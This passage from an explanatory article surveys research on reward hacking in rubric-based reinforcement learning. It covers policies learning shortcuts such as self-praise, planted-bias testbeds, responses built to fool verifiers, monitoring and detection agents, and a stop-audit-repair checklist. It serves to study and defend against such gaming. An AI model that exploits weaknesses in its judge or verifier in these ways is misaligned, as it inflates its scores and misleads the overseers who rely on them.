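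The 78.4% may overstate how much a patient or doctor would prefer the original. The rubric-free judges had instructions to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard in medicine, but it penalises the habit the policy had learned, and no human experts compared the responses.

The decline also depended on the prompts. On HealthBench prompts, the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. This may be partly because its responses grew less on these prompts, to 1.7 times their original length. HealthBench's rubrics, which put more weight on faults, can't explain the smaller decline, because neither the training nor the rubric-free judges used them.

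Overall quality fell less with a stronger training judge than with the weak one. The drop shrank from 2.26 points to about 1 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Calling three frontier models for every prompt at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how far the policy's ordinary responses are from those it would write with the rubric in its instructions.

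The team first puts the rubric in the instructions and samples ten responses to each test prompt. It then calculates how probable the policy finds those same responses with and without the rubric:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative. If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, which means tokens are on average about 26% less probable without the rubric (e^−0.3 is about 0.74). As the policy learns to meet the rubrics' criteria without seeing them, the gap rises towards zero. When the gap stops rising, the policy has probably stopped learning to meet the criteria, and the team should stop the run.

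In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak medical judge, both peaked at step 250, while the training judge's score kept rising until nearly the end of the run. Across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score out of 100. Choosing the checkpoint that the training judge scored highest lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

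The gap can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric, because it is computed with the rubric as the target. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, so a team relying on it would have kept training even though rubric-free judges preferred the original model.

### Finding when hacking starts

To test a detector, researchers need runs in which they know when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed for this called CHERRL. It adds a known bias to an ordinary judge:

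reward = judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 if not. Because the testbed records the bonus separately from the rest of the reward, researchers can see when the policy starts to earn its reward from the bonus. Wang and colleagues place the start of hacking at the first step where the bonus adds a substantial amount to the average reward and the feature is common among high-scoring responses. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

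One study trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and on instruction following. In each of eight runs, the reward included a bonus for one planted feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The policy exploited the feature in six runs. With the bonus for self-praise, its HealthBench score fell from 42.8% to 36.1%, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4%.

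Hacking began at step 68 for blessings in medical answers and at step 478 for self-praise in instruction following. In both tasks, it began sooner when the feature had appeared more often in good responses than in poor ones early in training, though each task had only three runs. This suggests that a team should watch harmless-looking habits that often accompany good answers, since ordinary training makes those habits more common before the policy starts to overuse them.

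Wang and colleagues also built a detector, an AI agent that reads the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores in the training logs, but not the bonus. The agent compares early responses with late ones, guesses what shortcut the policy may have found, counts how often it occurs, and searches for the step where it began to spread. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of that step were off by 20 steps on average. General coding agents also detected hacking in every run, but their average errors ranged from 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged responses one step at a time each missed hacking in three of the six runs.

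All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the detector raises false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas an ordinary judge has several. The detector can suggest what to look for in the responses, but it doesn't repair the reward.

### Changing which criteria count

A rubric that stays the same throughout training gives the policy a fixed target to exploit. Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which leaves a random part of each rubric out of the score at every step. It uses the same remaining criteria for all responses to a prompt, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so dropout needs no extra judging.

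Dropout doesn't change which responses training favours on average, but it makes the reward noisier for a response whose lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 10 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria worth 1 point each. If the team drops each criterion with probability 0.5, both lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the first and about 1.6 for the second. Training should therefore make steadier progress towards responses that are better on many criteria.

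Yang and colleagues treat this as motivation, not as a proven mechanism. One reason to doubt the mechanism is that the method randomly chooses which criteria to leave out for each prompt separately. If a shortcut works on every prompt, such as opening with a tidy list, a policy that uses it will still earn the reward on about half the prompts at each step.

The team trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored responses on benchmarks outside the training data.

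| Benchmark and training method | Best score during the run | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. The method is therefore most useful when a team can't tell where the peak is. Dropping about 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

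The gain in medicine is uncertain. In two medical runs with half the criteria dropped, one smaller model scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so only one of the two runs showed a benefit. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is larger than this variation, but it also comes from single runs. Like Mahmoud's team, most of these researchers work at Scale AI, and the two papers share an author, so this isn't independent confirmation of the earlier findings.

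Some rubrics repeat the same requirement in different words. If three criteria are near-copies and the team drops each independently with probability 0.5, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the main comparisons. However, the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of two repeated medical runs with ordinary dropout, and block dropout shows no gain over the better one.

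Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. Online rubric updates are meant to do this by changing the criteria during training as new faults appear. Mahmoud and colleagues cite two such methods: OnlineRubrics, which derives new criteria by comparing pairs of responses, and DR Tulu, which trains a research assistant on evolving rubrics. They list online updates as a next step for their own setup but didn't test them. An expert should still read the top-scoring responses, just as they should when a model refines a rubric before training. The team also needs a separate rubric or test that stays fixed, because scores from different versions of a rubric aren't comparable.

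### Making each verdict harder to fool

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes how the verifier scores each criterion. The method, developed at Huawei, is for models that answer questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts that value from the response and a fixed program compares it with the reference. The extracting model can't see the reference, so it can't copy the right value from it. A judge still decides criteria that need interpretation, but it can't see the image, so it can't work out the answer itself and credit the response with it.

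The method also divides criteria into essential and additional ones. A response gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, so extra detail can't make up for a serious mistake.

To test the scoring, the team made several kinds of bad responses, 250 of each. The table shows how often the verifier gave undeserved credit.

| Version | Wrong but plausible | No final answer | Designed to fool the verifier |
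|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.6% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| References no longer hidden | 7.5% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No fixed program | 7.1% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

On ordinary responses, all three versions were about 95% accurate, so a test without deliberately bad answers would not have revealed the difference. Even the full method gave undeserved credit on 18.0% of the attacks, which leaves plenty for a policy to exploit. The false positive rate on the attacks was 21.4% for extracted values and 13.7% for the judge's own verdicts. A fixed program can't help if the model extracts a value that isn't in the response.

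Training with the method raised average scores on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over ordinary answer checking. The team used those same benchmarks to choose each run's best checkpoint. The main comparison was with answer checking, not ordinary rubric rewards, so it doesn't show how much each repair would improve an existing rubric system. Frontier models wrote the rubrics, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric that misses an important step still limits the method.

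### Learning mainly from rejections

Many verifiers are better at finding faults than at confirming that a response is right. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this with the short public test suites that come with programming problems. Every program that failed the tests was wrong, but so were 20% to 67% of those that passed, depending on the benchmark and the model.

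This method makes rejected responses less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones. Lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others, which may be no better. The method therefore scales each penalty by the share of responses to the same prompt that passed. If 4 of 16 pass, the 12 rejected ones each get a quarter of the full penalty. If none pass, the prompt doesn't change the policy. The penalty on a response also shrinks as the policy becomes less likely than the original model to write it.

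Across programming, logic and mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts when trained with Xu and colleagues' method, compared with 48.9% with GRPO and 46.9% before training. The results were much less favourable for a single attempt. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, the model solved 26.9% at the first attempt with the new method, compared with 37.2% with GRPO and 25.0% before training. The method is therefore much better suited to a system that can generate many programs and has a good way to choose among them than to a chatbot that gives one answer.

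It also depends on the verifier catching a reasonable share of errors. On olympiad mathematics, where an AI verifier flagged only 9% to 13% of wrong answers, the method scored about 1 point above GRPO with one model and about half a point below it with the other. The study did not include training on rubrics. A rubric judge's rejections might be reliable enough to use this way, but they would not reveal faults that the rubric omits.

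### What the training logs can't reveal

In general, no monitor can use the training logs alone to find wrong responses that the verifier accepted. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two possible cases with the same prompts, policy and verifier. The verifier accepts only correct responses in one case, but accepts some wrong ones in the other. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so with the same random choices, it produces identical logs in both cases. A monitor that reads only the logs must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

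The same reasoning limits automatic repairs. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of response, only one kind is correct, and the logs don't show which. A correction that suppresses one kind could then remove the correct responses instead of the wrong ones. So no method that uses only the logs can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct responses.

The proof assumes that the verifier stays fixed, gives only accept or reject verdicts, and never rejects a correct response. The monitor still fails if the verifier rejects some correct responses. More importantly, the proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about what counts as correct. A person or AI agent who knows that self-praise doesn't improve medical advice can spot that shortcut in the logs. The theorem is therefore consistent with the CHERRL detector's success, but it means that no signal calculated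 from the logs, including the self-internalization gap, can guarantee that the accepted responses are correct.

An audit supplies the missing information: someone checks which responses in a sample of accepted ones are correct. Moya and colleagues built a correction that makes the errors found in the audit less likely, without changing how fast acceptance is rising. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so reducing the errors at the same rate of acceptance must increase the number of correct responses.

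One test of the correction used a model with half a billion parameters that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct at the end and wrong elsewhere. Ordinary GRPO taught the model to copy the hint. The verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% of the final answers were correct when audits covered every accepted response, and 95.2% when they covered a quarter of them.

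These audits were free and never wrong because a program had the correct digits. In a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, if the verifier accepted half of the responses, auditing a quarter of those would mean checking roughly 660,000, far more than experts could label. For most teams, audits are more useful for deciding when to stop training and what to repair than for correcting every update.

Auditing early is also useful. In simpler simulations by Moya and colleagues, the outcome depended on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, it rose at first and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout. Those thresholds apply only to the simulations, but when a policy already produces many accepted errors, training has more of them to reinforce.

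### Stop, audit, repair

Before the run, the team should set aside a few hundred prompts and keep their rubrics fixed. It should also save a checkpoint of the policy at regular intervals during the run, so that it can return to an earlier version.

Stop:

1. Score the responses to these prompts at every checkpoint with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another developer. Pause if the training judge's score keeps rising while the stronger judge's score stays flat or falls for several checkpoints.
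2. Track response length and look for phrases or formats that are spreading. Pause for a sharp change even if both judges approve, because both may be using the same incomplete rubric.

Audit:

3. Have experts compare responses from the original model, the best earlier checkpoint and the current one. They should work without the rubric and without knowing which model wrote which response.
4. Have them label about 100 high-scoring responses, each to a different prompt, from an early checkpoint and another 100 from the current one. With samples of that size, a rise in wrong responses from 10% to 25% is unlikely to be chance.
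5. For each wrong response, find out whether the judge misapplied a criterion or no criterion covered the fault.

Repair:

6. If the judge misapplied a criterion, reword or split that criterion, extract definite values for a program to check, or use a stronger judge.
7. If the rubric missed the fault, add a criterion or a penalty and make any essential requirement a condition for receiving a reward. Try the new rubric on known good and bad answers before using it.
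8. Restart from the last checkpoint that the experts judged sound, since the current policy may keep the habits it has learned. If no repair is ready, use that checkpoint and end the run.
9. Audit fresh responses after the restart, because the policy may find a different error in the repaired reward.
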